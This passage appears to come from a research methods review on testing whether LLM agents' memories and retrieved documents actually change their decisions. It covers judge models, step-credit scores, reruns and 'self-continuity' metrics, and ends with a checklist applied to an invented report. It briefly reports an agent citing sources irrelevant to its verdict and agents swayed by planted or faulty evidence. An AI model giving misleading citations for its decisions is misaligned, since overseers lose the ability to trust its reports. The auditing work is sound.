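Faulty scores made no more difference than rerunning the agent. The changes that recurred in all eight batches involved only two claims. The study is good evidence that faulty scores can change which evidence an agent uses, but it gives no sign that they often do.

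### Explanations, citations and matching text

Rerunning decisions takes time and money, so people often look for signs of memory use in a single recorded run. These signs can help them choose which records to test, but they can't replace the test.

A model's explanation of its decision is a hypothesis about what produced it. DeepSeek's mention of "similar past cases" at the refund desk suggested which records to edit, but only editing them showed that they affected its decision.

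Citations can mislead even when software checks them. In the SciFact experiments, the tools confirmed that the agent had read each sentence it cited, but Gemma's citations for the FoxO3a claim were irrelevant to its verdict. An agent can also use a record without citing it.

Text overlap between a memory and a later action is also weak evidence that the memory influenced the action, because the agent may have had the same information from elsewhere. For example, a note that recommends running the tests will match what almost every coding agent does anyway.

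In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu and colleagues tried to exclude such coincidences. They recorded the exact text that each memory delivery added to the prompt, and a second model compared it with everything else the agent could see. This judge counted an entry as "acted on" if one of the following was true:

- The agent used a specific fact or instruction from the entry that no earlier source had given for the same purpose.
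- The agent explicitly credited the entry for an action.
- The agent changed course immediately after receiving the entry, in a direction that the entry specified.

The judge then traced the consequences to the end of the run. Software rejected the judge's answer if the judge had not read in full every step it cited.

Even with these precautions, the judge could not determine the effect of 213 of the 714 entries the agent acted on. It found beneficial use in 383 runs that had a test result, but 260 of these were on tasks the agent had also solved in all four of its runs without memory. An entry may have helped in those runs without being necessary for success.

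Most surprising successes also had no visible connection to memory. In 71 runs with memory, the agent solved a task that it had failed in all four runs without memory, but the judge found beneficial use of memory in only 6 of them. The others may have been luck, or the judge may have missed the effect. The recorded runs don't show which, because nobody reran them from the same point without the memory.

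### Scores that assign credit to individual steps

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) explains that a reward at the end of an agent's run gives little information about which step or memory operation caused the outcome. Some training methods therefore score each step by how much it seems to have contributed. An auditor might take a high score for a memory lookup as proof that the lookup mattered.

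In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Heady Zhang (2026) compared three such scores with the results of reruns in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. The scores were a judge model's rating, the change in an action's probability once the model was given the outcome, and the agent's own confidence.

At each decision in 50 runs, Zhang tried to find four alternative actions that the same model might have taken. Zhang then reran the original action and each alternative at least three times, continuing to the end of the task. The step's contribution was

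average success after the original action − average success after the alternatives

Of the 1,768 decision points with enough alternatives, 30.5% showed any difference. A correct action can have no effect on whether the agent succeeds if it would have succeeded or failed anyway.

The original version of the paper reported that none of the three scores identified the important steps better than chance. The median rank correlation with the reruns was 0.02 for the outcome-based score and 0.11 for the judge. The outcome-based score mostly reflected the probability the agent had assigned to its own action, with a correlation of 0.75.

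Zhang's description of the judge as "no better than chance" was too strong. The 95% interval for the judge's correlation was 0.03 to 0.17, and the judge agreed with the reruns on whether a step was above or below its run's median in 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Zhang based the description on the overlap between the judge's interval and the one for randomly shuffled scores, but overlapping intervals do not show that two quantities are equal. The revised version reports modest agreement between the judge and the reruns.

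The reruns were also an imprecise standard. An action that fails three times out of three could still have a 63% chance of success, because three failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. In the revised version, the rankings of decision points from two independent sets of reruns had a correlation of only 0.33. A low correlation between a score and the reruns may therefore partly reflect noise in the reruns.

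Zhang also used the scores to choose where in a run to go back and try a different action. This succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than repeating the original action at the same place, which shows that trying another action helped. It succeeded only 3.3 points more often than trying a different action at a random place, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the test doesn't establish that the scores helped in choosing the place. An auditor who deletes high-scoring records should likewise compare the result with deleting random records.

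### Frequency, mechanism and other models

Even a well-run audit of selected cases does not show how often an effect occurs in ordinary use. In the refund study, changing the recorded decisions raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points on close calls. If close calls made up 5% of all requests and the change had no effect on the rest, the increase across all requests would be about 2 points. Finding the share of close calls requires a random sample of real requests.

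A changed verdict doesn't identify the mechanism either. After seeing three approvals, a model might copy the most common decision or infer that the shop applies its policy generously. Editing separate features of the records can rule out some of these explanations, but several internal processes could still produce the same pattern of answers.

Results may also fail to carry over to another model. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, tested whether a short audit could predict a model's response to a larger body of evidence. Each agent saw two opposing sets of five documents about remote work. Usman measured how six decisions differed between the two sets and used this difference to predict how the agent would respond to sets of 45 other documents.

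In a separate study of three versions of the Codex agent, the short audit ranked the larger effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, but none of those effects was individually significant after correction for multiple tests. The ranking is useful for deciding what to test next, but it does not show that the documents changed any particular agent's decisions. Usman limits the conclusion to this artificial domain because the risk depends on the model, the task, the documents and the software around the model.

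### What a "self-continuity" score measures

Jia uses "self-continuity" for the causal state binding score that rewards an agent for keeping to a long-term commitment supplied in the prompt. The calculation would be the same if the prompt described the commitment as the customer's instead of the agent's. The score measures how the agent responds to a supplied field, and that response is not evidence of a self just because of the field's label.

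The same study also rates how closely the agent's written description of its own state matches its action. This score averaged about 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the behavioural score was high. The two results are compatible because an agent can follow a commitment in its prompt without writing a self-description that matches what it does. Jia does not claim that the models have agency or human-like cognition.

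Other definitions of continuity have similar limits. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines it as one minus the distance between successive states of the software that supplies an agent's identity. A text file that never changed would have a perfect score. The paper separately measures consistency by whether an agent gives stable answers to questions about its identity, and a program that always printed the same name would score well on that measure.

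*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) treats continuity as the minimum requirement for reliable agency and for any functional equivalent of consciousness. Even if this is right, continuity alone would not show that a system is conscious.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models to use "I" for different things, such as their weights, a single running instance or a whole family of models, and tests whether their behaviour changes. A change would show that the training had an effect, but not that the model experiences itself as continuing over time. The paper explicitly leaves open whether the models have any capacities beyond generating text.

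### A checklist applied to one claim

The following claim comes from an invented report: "Our assistant applies lessons from past cases to 30% of customer requests, and its stable judgement shows a continuing self."

The researchers ran each of 40 close calls once with the assistant's own notes and once with notes from another office. The verdict changed in 12 cases. With its own notes, the assistant mentioned them in 34 of its 40 explanations, and it had a self-continuity score of 0.95. When the researchers repeated the run with the assistant's own notes, the verdict changed in 9 of the 40 cases, as reported in an appendix.

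| Question | Answer in the report | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Did anything besides the memory differ? | The complete prompts match except for the notes | Different evidence does not explain the changes |
| How much do repeated runs disagree? | 9 of 40 with the same notes | The exchange added only 3 changes, which chance could easily produce |
| Did edits that kept the meaning have less effect? | Nobody tested this | There is no evidence that the content mattered |
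| Did the researchers fix the warranted verdicts in advance? | No | "Applies lessons" has no support |
| How did they choose the cases? | They took only close calls | The 30% does not describe customer requests in general |
| Could the unchanged verdicts hide an effect? | A summary of the old notes stayed in the prompt | The 28 unchanged verdicts do not show that the notes had no effect |
| Which outputs did they record, and when? | Only the final verdict | Effects on what the assistant read or cited remain unknown |
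| Does the claim depend on explanations, citations or credit scores? | 34 explanations mention the notes | The notes are worth testing, but the mentions do not show that they changed a verdict |
| Which systems did they test? | One model with one prompt | The result may not hold for others |
| Does any label claim more than the measurement shows? | "Self-continuity" | The assistant kept to a commitment that the prompt supplied |

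The evidence supports a much narrower statement: "On 40 close calls, one model's verdicts differed in 12 cases after we exchanged its notes, and in 9 cases between two runs with the same notes. We could not tell whether the notes affected its decisions." To find out, the researchers would need more requests, repeated runs with both sets of notes, and an exchange that also replaces the summary.
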